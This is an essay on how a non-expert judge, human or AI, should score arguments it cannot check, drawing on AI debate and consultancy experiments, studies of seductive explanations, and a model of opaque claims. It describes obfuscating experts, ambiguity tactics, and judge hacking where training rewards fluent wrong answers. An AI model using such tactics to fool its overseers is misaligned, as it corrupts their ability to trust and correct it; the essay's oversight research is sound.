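# How a non-expert judge should score arguments it cannot follow

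## The judge's problem and the four possible scores

Courts and philosophers have long faced the problem of judging arguments without the expertise to check them. AI safety researchers took it up in the late 2010s, because the people who rate an AI system's answers may know less about the subject than the system does. A puzzle about ice is a small example. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise?

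In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments they ran at the AI company OpenAI in the second half of 2019 to study how laypeople can get correct answers from experts. They used this question, which comes from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles. The team wanted problems that its experts understood well and that smart, attentive judges still got wrong. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In early trials on various questions, even motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably pick the right answer.

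Suppose two physicists answer the ice question. One argues that the level stays the same. Moving the bubble to the top of the ice would not change the weight, so the ice would displace as much water as before. Popping the bubble would then leave ordinary floating ice, which displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much water. The other physicist argues that the level rises, because the ice sinks lower once the air escapes, so it displaces more water and the water spills over.

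The first physicist is right, but a layperson has trouble seeing why the second is wrong, and the remaining answer also has a plausible argument for it. In *Icebergs in Baths*, on the site Physics Forums, a reader of Epstein's book with the username neorich argued that air has weight, so the floating ice must displace enough water to carry both the ice and the air. When the ice melts, the air drifts off, and the level should fall. Other users pointed out that this would work for compressed air, but a bubble at ordinary pressure is no heavier than the air around it, so it makes no more difference than a gap of the same size in the top of the ice. Even though neorich already had the correct answer in print, with a sound argument that seemed reasonable, neorich could not find the fault in the rival argument.

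The judge is a layperson, either a human or an AI model, who must score an argument without the expertise to assess it directly. An argument is opaque if the judge cannot follow it well enough to check it, whether or not it is sound. An honest expert argues only for what it believes is true, but may be unable to explain it to the judge. An obfuscating expert makes an argument hard to follow so that nobody finds its errors.

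### Why an argument is opaque

Some subjects are so hard that an honest expert who knows the right answer cannot explain it clearly, even to a patient judge. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Their debaters knew the right answer from video footage but could not find a compelling explanation for it.

Other arguments are opaque because the expert explains them badly or is hiding an error. Both happened in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges answered questions about stories they could not read, with help from experts who could. When two experts argued against each other, 46% of the judges' errors occurred because the expert on the correct side missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When judges heard a single expert, 52% of their errors occurred because that expert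 obscured the relevant evidence.

The claim that the water rises shows how the hiding can work. "The iceberg" can mean the whole floating object, including the air, or only the ice. When the air escapes, the displacement of the ice alone increases, but the water level depends on the displacement of the whole object, which does not increase. An expert who never says which meaning they intend can defend each step under whichever reading makes it true. Barnes and colleagues saw this tactic in their own physics debates. They could not fix it by ruling against whoever spoke ambiguously, because their debaters had 250 characters for an argument, and at that length honest debaters are ambiguous too.

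In all of these cases the judge sees the same thing, a passage of physics it cannot check. What the judge should conclude from being unable to check it therefore depends on facts outside the passage, most importantly how often the experts it deals with are hiding something.

### The four scores

Suppose that, before hearing anyone, the judge gives 40% to "stays the same", 40% to "rises" and 20% to "falls". It then hears the physicist who says the level stays the same, but cannot follow the argument. It has four options.

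- It can abstain, which means giving no verdict or score, or referring the question to someone else. Here it would answer "I don't know", or ask a third physicist.
- It can keep the prior, scoring the claim at the probability it gave before the argument. "Stays the same" remains at 40%.
- It can penalize opacity, scoring the argument below the prior because it is opaque. The claim drops to 30%, say.
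- It can defer, accepting the expert's conclusion without following the argument. "Stays the same" goes up to however reliable the judge thinks physicists are on such questions.

The second physicist complicates the last two. A judge that wants to defer must decide to whom, a problem Goldman (2001) set out in *Experts* for laypeople facing rival authorities. A judge that penalizes opacity by marking both claims down to 30% has to give the missing 20 points to "falls", a wrong answer that neither physicist defended. Penalizing both sides makes little sense as an estimate of the truth, though it may still make sense as a message to the experts.

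Abstaining and keeping the prior are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2023) wanted a judge choosing between two answers to stay at 50-50 without fully satisfactory reasons for one side, even if that side had clearly argued better. On a two-way question, 50-50 is the natural prior, and it is also the closest a judge who must give a score can come to abstaining. Christiano gave slightly different advice in a reply to *How should AI debate be judged?*, a question abramdemski (2020) posted on the AI Alignment Forum. He told judges to give their best guess when time runs out. For claims that are hard to establish directly, he expected that guess to rest on the judge's priors.

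### Two ways to be wrong

A judge makes a false acceptance when it scores a wrong claim as right, and a false rejection when it scores a right claim as wrong. Believing "rises" is a false acceptance, and turning down "stays the same" is a false rejection. Abstaining avoids both errors but leaves the question open. Bowman was content to leave many questions unresolved so long as the ones that did resolve were right.

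Precautions against accepting false claims tend to make a judge reject more true ones, and vice versa. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyze this tradeoff in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a person questions an AI model about a claim and checks the details it supplies. The person accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it at the first failure. Each additional check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance for a true claim to fail because the model or the person makes a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a false claim passes any one check half the time, and that a true claim fails one check in twenty by mistake. If acceptance takes five passes, the person accepts about 3% of false claims (0.5 to the fifth power) but wrongly rejects about 23% of true ones, since only 77% pass all five checks (0.95 to the fifth). In the paper's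 protocol, a claim is also rejected by default if the person runs out of rounds, so an unfinished review produces an error only when the claim is true.

### Where the problem arises

American federal courts have written rules for this problem, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) traces how they changed. Under the 1923 *Frye* standard, a trial judge could in effect defer to a field, rather than to one witness, by checking whether its scientists generally accepted a method. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, the trial judge has had to decide whether the method is reliable. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that this turned judges into "amateur scientists". The side offering the expert must show that the method is more likely than not reliable, so in principle the judge should exclude testimony that stays opaque. When *Daubert*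 went back to the appeals court, that court excluded the plaintiffs' experts because they had offered only their qualifications, conclusions and assurances.

A referee for a scientific journal is in a similar position when a paper goes beyond their field, and the referee may now be an AI. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists peer review among the jobs that people now propose for AI judges, along with grading students, moderating content and assessing job applications.

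The problem may matter most in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that rate well. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that such feedback becomes hard to use once AI systems match or exceed human abilities on a wide range of tasks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on expert evaluation, argues that non-specialists already cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. It also reports that a frontier model, used as a judge without calibration to experts, agreed poorly with their consensus, and that rewriting its instructions did not close the gap.

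Barnes and colleagues began OpenAI's 2019 experiments from the premise that if you hire a physicist and pay by how good the answers look to a layperson, you encourage lazy and incorrect answers. In the ice cube example, a fluent "it rises" earns as much as a correct "it stays the same" if the layperson cannot tell which is right, so the physicist earns nothing extra by working the problem out. The wrong answer earns more if it fits the layperson's intuitions better. Their example from AI was an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because that behaviour looked right in the flat video clip the human rater saw.

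Professional pride may keep a human physicist honest under such a contract. Training has no equivalent safeguard, because it reinforces whatever scored well. Judge hacking means winning a high score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of being right. A better judge may not be enough to prevent it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that larger or more varied AI judges do not restore trustworthy supervision where checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one.

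### Consultancy and debate

Researchers mostly study the problem with two set-ups. One is consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge without an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. The consultant is randomly assigned to defend either the right answer or the wrong one, and the judge asks questions until it is ready to decide. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single AI model's answer is already in much the same position as this judge.

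In debate, two experts argue against each other before the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to bring up anything that would defeat the other's case, so the judge never has to compare every destination.

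The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical claim. If the physicist says the water rises, for example, an opponent could ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw. It fails against an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument whose flaw neither side can find, even though both know its conclusion is false. Experimenters still use both set-ups. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue before non-expert human judges, with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn.

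### A correct verdict and a good incentive

A judge that scores one answer and never meets the expert again only needs to score it accurately. If the scores determine the expert's pay or are used to train the expert, they also influence the expert's later answers, and the most accurate score now may encourage worse answers later.

The scoring in Michael and colleagues' experiment shows how the two aims get tangled. The judge's score was

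$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally put on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times it chose to continue. Leaving the small charge for length aside, a judge at 50% scores −1. A judge at 90% scores about −0.15 if it is right and −3.3 if it is wrong. Over many questions the best plan is to report what one really believes, so a judge that has learned nothing should stay at 50%. But each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge put on that debater's answer. If an obfuscating debater confuses the judge into staying at 50%, both debaters get −1. The judge has reported its uncertainty accurately, while the obfuscator has escaped a loss and the honest debater has earned nothing for being right.

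Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and so to rule against anyone caught in a lie. They knew this assumption might be false. They reasoned that if honesty wins whenever the assumption is true, the best strategy is to be honest, and it matters little how the judge rules when both sides are lying. They were less sure that this applies to training, where a model that is still learning may need some reward for becoming less dishonest.

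The exchange on the Alignment Forum was about the same difficulty. abramdemski worried that a judge who gives an honest probability will be lenient with whichever debater it has learned to expect to be truthful, and so weaken that debater's reason to stay truthful. Vanessa Kosoy replied that the judge should give its honest opinion anyway, and that the AI system should learn the rest of what it needs from other data, such as records of human debates.

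## Checking whether you have followed the argument

The four scores are meant for arguments the judge cannot follow, so the judge must first check whether it can follow the argument. Its feeling of understanding is a poor guide. In experiments, people have given credit for meaningless material and marked down sound writing because it was wordy. They have also felt sure they understood things they then failed to explain.

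### Credit for what makes no sense

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that social scientists were too impressed by equations. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he tested this online with 200 American adults who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, with symbols that referred to nothing in either abstract.

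The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, but the effect varied by field. The 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, which is not a reliable difference. The 84 from the humanities and social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and the 31 from other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read between 10 and 100, so practice at reading research did not seem to help. Knowing mathematics may have helped, though Eriksson notes that the groups could differ in other ways.

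Weisberg, Keil and colleagues had found something similar with brain science in 2008. They gave people explanations of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some versions added that brain scans link the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which improves neither explanation. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), the brain science in the 2008 study raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts, who found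 good explanations less satisfying with it.

The effect has held up fairly well, though it is small and uneven. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. They also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than null ones, so the true average may be lower. They estimated that a new experiment might find an effect between −0.22 and 0.72, a range that includes no effect and even a reversed one. Brain images have less effect than written neuroscience. Michael et al. (2013), a different Michael from the one behind the debate experiment, combined ten experiments of their own with data from an earlier, much-cited study and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article.

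In the meta-analysis, irrelevant neuroscience had a stronger effect when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or said how convincing something was. It therefore seems to act most on the feeling a judge would consult to decide whether it had followed an argument.

Väth and colleagues also ran two studies. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. That result comes from a single item, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. In the second study, 430 people online rated explanations of 18 findings, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise.

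I find it more worrying that people barely separated good explanations from bad ones.

On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations in the online study averaged 0.89 and bad ones averaged 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Even some people with years in academic neuroscience rated bad explanations 2 or 3.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found with 322 people that longer explanations were also more satisfying, and that adding neuroscience increased satisfaction separately from length. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other things people like in an explanation, including extra causes and labels that name the phenomenon without explaining it.

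People can also find nonsense somewhat profound when it has no science in it. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) used websites that randomly combine buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their first study, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated the profundity of ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very), giving an average of 2.6. In the third, 114 American adults gave an average of 2.72 to a mix of random sentences and vague real tweets, 3.05 to well-known motivational quotations and 1.44 to mundane statements like "Newborn babies require constant attention".

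These numbers probably overstate how gullible people are. The instructions told participants that the researchers were interested in "how people experience the profound" and asked them to think about what each statement might mean, and four of the five possible ratings indicated at least some profundity. Calling a sentence profound is also not the same as believing it. Still, participants rated the nonsense much closer to the real quotations than to the plain truths. People who did better on a set of reasoning problems rated the nonsense lower without rating the quotations reliably lower, which suggests that they were detecting a difference and not just rating everything harshly. In a fourth study, with 232 people, the link between reasoning and telling nonsense from real quotations was too weak to be reliable.

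Sperber's *The Guru Effect* proposes that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp" because of how they trust and interpret authorities. Readers who trust a speaker expect the words to mean something worthwhile, so when they find no meaning, they are more likely to decide that the thought is too deep than that the words are empty. Experiments by Hoogeveen and colleagues support the part about trust. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* recounts that participants around the world rated an obscure statement as more profound when it came from a scientist than when it came from a spiritual guru. Hoogeveen and colleagues call this the Einstein effect. PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* (2022) points out that trusting such authorities usually serves people well, since teachers, doctors and scientists are often right.

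### Marks off for needless difficulty

Readers do not always reward difficult writing, though writers seem to expect them to. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. The paper's experiments suggest that this backfires.

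In the first, 71 students each read an extract from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer left some extracts unchanged, and in others replaced every possible noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67 and the wordiest versions −2.1. Swapping words mechanically can also produce clumsy prose, so another experiment instead shortened the long words in the abstract of a sociology dissertation. Its 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

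Oppenheimer calls the effect "extremely robust", which is too strong. The paper reports p-values below 0.05 for the application essays and for a comparison of two translations of Descartes, but its test statistics give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. (A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.) The participants were also all Stanford students, who could probably work out what the writer meant despite the long words, as Oppenheimer acknowledges.

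An older study, *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980), points the other way. It built on the "Dr. Fox" lecture, in which an actor's nonsense impressed a professional audience. Across ten management journals, reading difficulty had a correlation of about 0.7 with prestige among 20 academics. Because harder journals may cover harder subjects, Armstrong also wrote easier versions of the conclusions of four papers, and harder versions of two of them, while trying to keep the content the same. He then asked 32 management professors to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1. But the two hardest versions scored slightly below their originals, so the professors marked down easy prose more than they rewarded obscurity.

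The author's reputation explains little of the difference between the two studies. Oppenheimer named the author to half of the 39 students who read the Descartes translations. That raised their ratings of the author's intelligence by more than a point and a half, but the plainer translation did better in both groups. Armstrong's professors did not know who had written the passages, and they still marked down the easy ones.

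Whether the difficulty looks necessary explains more. A student reading an application full of long synonyms can work out the plain sentence they replaced and see that they add nothing, but a sociologist who cannot read an equation cannot tell that it adds nothing. The professors in Armstrong's study may have expected research to sound like research, and the easy versions, at roughly the reading level of a 14-year-old, were far simpler than any of the journals. Oppenheimer similarly suggests that experts may take a lack of jargon as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

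This is only a plausible reading, because none of these experiments directly varied whether the difficulty seemed necessary. If it is right, judges penalize difficulty when they can tell it is unnecessary and reward it when they cannot, which is the opposite of what they should do to catch hidden errors. Telling a judge to correct for difficulty may not fix this. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an essay in either normal print or faint, streaky print from a printer low on toner. Those given the faint print rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0), apparently because they blamed the printer for their difficulty and overcorrected.

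### Thinking you understand when you do not

A judge can also fail to follow an argument without noticing. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil showed how easily people mistake familiarity for understanding. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

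One likely reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. They rate their understanding lower when asked specifically about the mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI systems make explanations easier to get, because people can mistake a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one.

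Easy writing makes the problem worse. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, found that laypeople are more persuaded by scientific text that is easy to understand, and that such text leads them to overrate their ability to judge its claims. In a later study by Scharrer's group, 73 German adults read real articles and agreed more with the claims in those written for the public than in those written for experts. Fradera, reporting on that study for the British Psychological Society, adds that breezy, simplified articles can discourage readers from consulting an expert.

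The physicist who says that the melting ice cube raises the water level benefits because a layperson can follow every word of the argument without noticing that it switches from the whole floating object, air included, to the ice alone.

A judge's opinions can mislead it too. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers called the study sound when its result fitted their beliefs, and criticized the identical study when it did not. A judge who spots a flaw in an unwelcome argument should therefore ask whether it would have noticed the same flaw in a welcome one.

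### A test in three parts

A judge can test whether it has followed an argument by attempting three tasks that it might fail, rather than relying on the feeling of understanding. The evidence is strongest for the first task and weakest for the last.

The first check is to put the argument away and restate it step by step, explaining how each step leads to the next. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, trying to give this kind of explanation lowered people's confidence in their own understanding. The judge should avoid the expert's technical terms unless it can say what they mean, and should check that its version does more than repeat the conclusion. The bad explanations in the neuroscience studies only repeated the conclusion, yet readers in Väth and colleagues' online study still rated them above the middle of the scale. Restating is a limited check, though, because anyone can fluently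 retell the argument that the water rises.

The second task is to suppose that one step is false and predict what would change. The correct argument about the ice cube includes the step that floating ice melts into as much water as it displaced. That step is false if the ice floats in salt water. Salt water is denser, so the ice displaces a smaller volume of it than the fresh water it melts into, and the level rises. A judge who has only memorized the argument will probably still say that the level stays the same. Rozenblit and Keil's question about the mechanism was a similar test, but it was one part of a longer procedure, so the evidence for this task is less direct.

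In the third task, a helper who knows the subject alters one step of the argument, and the judge has to find it. In the correct argument, moving the bubble to the top of the ice would not change the ice's weight, so the ice would displace as much water as before. If the helper changes "weight" to "volume", the sentence sounds just as good but the reason is wrong, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water whatever its volume. If the argument has ten steps, a judge who guesses has a one in ten chance of finding the altered step, and a one in a hundred chance of succeeding twice in a row.

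The closest evidence for this last task comes from the second study by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, in which 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly. They usually picked the good one, but *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports an exception when only the bad explanation mentioned neuroscience. So the altered version should keep the original's jargon, length and tone, or the judge may choose by those instead. Picking the better of two explanations is also easier than finding a single bad step in a long argument, and the study does not show how well laypeople would do at the harder task.

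These experiments all tested people, so they do not settle whether a stray equation or a mention of the frontal lobe would sway an AI judge. The third task, however, is easier to give to an AI judge than to a person, who will remember the sound version after reading it. A model can score the sound and altered versions in separate sessions, with no memory of one when it scores the other. If its scores are the same over many pairs, the altered steps are not affecting its verdict, however well it explains its reasons.

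A judge that fails the test may still follow part of the argument. If it can restate nine steps but gets stuck on the tenth, it can ask about that step, and it needs one of the four scores only if the answers do not help.

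## The four scores compared in a worked example

A judge that fails the test has learned that it cannot follow the argument, but it still doesn't know how likely the claim is to be right. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how to calculate that probability and why it depends partly on how the judge scores.

Suppose 100 experts each bring the judge one claim. Seventy are honest and right, and 30 are obfuscators and wrong. Of the honest experts, 42 can give a checkable version of their argument, which the judge can verify step by step, and the judge scores their claims at 1. The other 28 cannot, perhaps because their subject is hard to explain. Wrong claims never have a checkable version. That leaves 58 opaque claims without one. The judge knows these numbers but cannot tell which of the 58 are right.

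### How likely an opaque claim is to be right

Before hearing any arguments, the judge gives each claim a 70% chance of being right. If everyone who can explain does so, 58 opaque claims remain, of which 28 are right. In general, if π is the prior and *u* is the share of right claims that stay opaque, the probability that an opaque claim is right is

$$P = \frac{\pi u}{\pi u + (1 - \pi)} = \frac{0.70 \times 0.40}{0.70 \times 0.40 + 0.30} \approx 0.48.$$

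Opacity is evidence against a claim here because the only claims that can avoid it are right ones. If no honest expert could explain anything, *u* would be 1 and the judge should stay at 0.70.

A judge that keeps its prior therefore scores opaque claims about 22 points too high on average. One measure of error is the sum of the squared gaps between each score and the truth (1 for a right claim, 0 for a wrong one). Deferring, which scores every opaque claim at 1, gives a total of 30. Keeping the prior gives 17.2, and scoring at 0.48 gives 14.5, the lowest possible. Marking opaque claims down further, to 0.30, raises the total to 16.4. A score of 0.48 already penalizes opacity, but a judge aiming only for accuracy would choose it too.

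### Two scores that confirm themselves

Suppose explaining takes an expert effort equivalent to losing 0.4 from the score. An expert who explains then ends up with 0.6, while an expert who doesn't explain gets whatever score the judge gives to claims it cannot follow. Experts who can explain will do so only if that score is less than 0.6.

If the judge scores opaque claims at 0.70, nobody explains, so all 100 claims are opaque and 70% of them are right. If the judge scores them at 0.48, all 42 people who can explain their claims do so, and 48% of the remaining opaque claims are right. Both scores match how often the opaque claims are right, so an audit of past scores would find nothing to correct in either case. But the total squared error is 21 at 0.70 and 14.5 at 0.48, because the judge who scores at 0.70 never finds out which 42 claims it could have verified.

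A score of 0.60 is also accurate if exactly 25 of the 42 experts explain, since 45 of the 75 opaque claims are then right. This outcome is unstable because if one more expert explains, the share of opaque claims that are right falls below 60%, the judge lowers its score, and the remaining experts start explaining too.

Both 0.70 and 0.48 are self-confirming only if the effort of explaining is between 0.30 and about 0.52. Below that range, experts explain even to the lenient judge, and above it they don't explain even to the strict one. The effort required can change quickly. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) describes security reports sent to curl, an open-source program for transferring data. Reporters used to find it very hard to produce a working demonstration of a flaw, but with AI it is now "just a prompt or two". The reports have also grown to hundreds of repetitive lines, but the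 maintainers can check a working demonstration without following all of that text.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. If a bank thinks a customer may default and charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. The paper looks for stable points, where retraining a model on the data it helped produce leaves the model unchanged. Both 0.70 and 0.48 are stable in this sense, so a judge at 0.70 will not learn from its own data that a better outcome exists.

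*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents a similar model of hiring, in which employers see a worker's group and a noisy test result, but not whether the worker has the skills for a better job. Employers who expect few qualified workers in a group demand higher test results from it. Workers in that group then have less reason to acquire the skills, so fewer do, and the employers' belief comes true even if the groups started out identical.

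In the judge's case a low opinion has the opposite effect, because a low score for opacity gives experts a reason to explain. Coate and Loury's findings about affirmative action are a closer parallel. The policy sometimes removes the stereotype, but employers who must promote a group they still think unqualified may lower their standard for it, and its workers may then invest less in skills because they expect to succeed without them. A generous score for opaque claims similarly discourages experts who could explain from doing so. Deferring is the extreme case, since an expert who gets 1 anyway will not explain, however little effort it takes.

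### When fabricating an argument has a cost

So far, the obfuscators have argued regardless of the score. Now suppose that fabricating a plausible argument lowers their payoff by 0.55, that staying out gives them a payoff of 0, and that honest experts can give an opaque argument without lowering theirs.

At a score of 0.48, every obfuscator would lose money by arguing, so they all stay out. But then all 28 opaque claims are right, and 0.48 is much too low. For the score to be accurate, just enough obfuscators must enter to make it so:

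$$\frac{28}{28 + x} = 0.55, \qquad x \approx 23.$$

With about 23 of the 30 obfuscators arguing, 55% of opaque claims are right and the obfuscators break even. The 42 still explain, because 0.60 is more than 0.55. The cost of fabrication now determines the score, so even with 100 potential obfuscators, only about 23 would enter. The lenient outcome is also still possible, because at 0.70 nobody explains and all 30 obfuscators profit.

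A judge that resets its score to match the latest results can end up in the lenient outcome by accident. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of cycle, in which someone fits a model and the data then shift in response. If the judge starts at 0.48, the obfuscators leave, every opaque claim turns out right, and the judge raises its score to 1. Then nobody bothers to explain and all 30 obfuscators return, so 70% of opaque claims are right. The judge moves to 0.70 and stays there. A judge that changed its score in small steps would instead hover around 0.55, provided that no step took it past 0.60.

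Alternatively, the judge could announce a score of 0.54 and refuse to change it. This deters every obfuscator, although the judge then knows that all the opaque claims it scores at 0.54 are correct. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) makes the general distinction between a stable model, which is the best response to the data it induces, and an optimal model, which has the lowest error once everyone has reacted to it. The two can differ. The table compares the policies when fabrication costs 0.55.

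| Policy (score for an opaque claim) | Each of the 42 who can explain | Each of the 28 who cannot | Each obfuscator | Wrong claims argued | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer (1.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 30 | 30.0 |
| Keep the prior (0.70) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 30 | 21.0 |
| Penalize, at the accurate score (0.55) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 23 | 12.6 |
| Penalize, fixed in advance (0.54) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
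| Penalize heavily (0.30) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Abstain and pay nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no score given |

Every kind of expert does best under a judge that defers, including the honest experts who can explain, because they no longer have to. A judge should therefore be wary of complaints about strictness, even from experts it trusts. But the 28 who are right and cannot show it have a fair complaint. They have hidden nothing, and they lose the most when the judge gets stricter. In economic models of disclosure, silence is not proof of bad news, because some people, like these 28, have nothing they can show.

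Cutting the score from 0.54 to 0.30 takes another 0.24 from each of the 28 and gains the judge nothing, since the obfuscators have already left. In practice the judge will not know the cost of fabrication to two decimal places, and the cost will vary between obfuscators, so the judge has to choose a safety margin, and a larger margin takes more from each of the 28.

The curl project had a similar experience. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, recounts that the project closed its bounty programme in February 2026 because of a flood of junk reports written with AI. By April, 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood, even though about twice as many reports were arriving as in 2025. Removing the reward may have driven out people who were fabricating reports, as the model predicts. But the AI tools had also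 improved, and many other open-source projects saw the same change in quality, so I would not attribute most of the improvement to ending the bounty.

### What a referral is worth

A judge may also have to act on a claim, for example by publishing a paper or admitting testimony. Suppose it still rewards experts by score, but loses one point for each false acceptance or false rejection. Accepting an opaque claim loses 1 − *P* on average, and rejecting it loses *P*. The better verdict loses the smaller of the two, so referring the claim to someone who always gets it right saves an average of min(*P*, 1 − *P*). That is 0.48 when everyone who can explain does so, and 0.30 when nobody does.

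This gives the rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states for yes-or-no questions. If the penalty for a referral is *c*, the judge should accept a claim when *P* is above 1 − *c*, reject it when *P* is below *c*, and refer it in between. With a penalty of 0.2, the judge should refer opaque claims whether *P* is 0.48 or 0.70. With a penalty of 0.35, it should still refer them at 0.48 but accept them all at 0.70, despite the errors.

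On plain verdicts with equal losses, explanations barely help. When nobody explains, the judge accepts everything and makes 30 false acceptances. When all 42 explain, it rejects the 58 opaque claims and makes 28 false rejections. The explanations take the experts 16.8 points of effort (42 × 0.4) and reduce the judge's errors by only two. Explanations help more when the judge can refer claims at a loss of 0.2 points each, because they cut its total loss from 20 points to 11.6. That reduction of 8.4 points is still smaller than the experts' effort.

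*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested referral between AI judges. A cheap model called JEV chose the better of two answers and gave a probability that its choice was right. If the probability was at least 0.9, the choice stood. Otherwise JEV referred the pair to GPT-6, which cost far more. JEV referred 31% of the 1,610 pairs, and these included 85% of the pairs it had judged wrongly. The two models together were right 93.4% of the time, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. An earlier paper, *Trust or Escalate* (2024), set the threshold to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with most human judges.

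Real referees make mistakes, so min(*P*, 1 − *P*) is an upper limit on what a referral is worth. On a benchmark of hard questions, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and also made the other 15.

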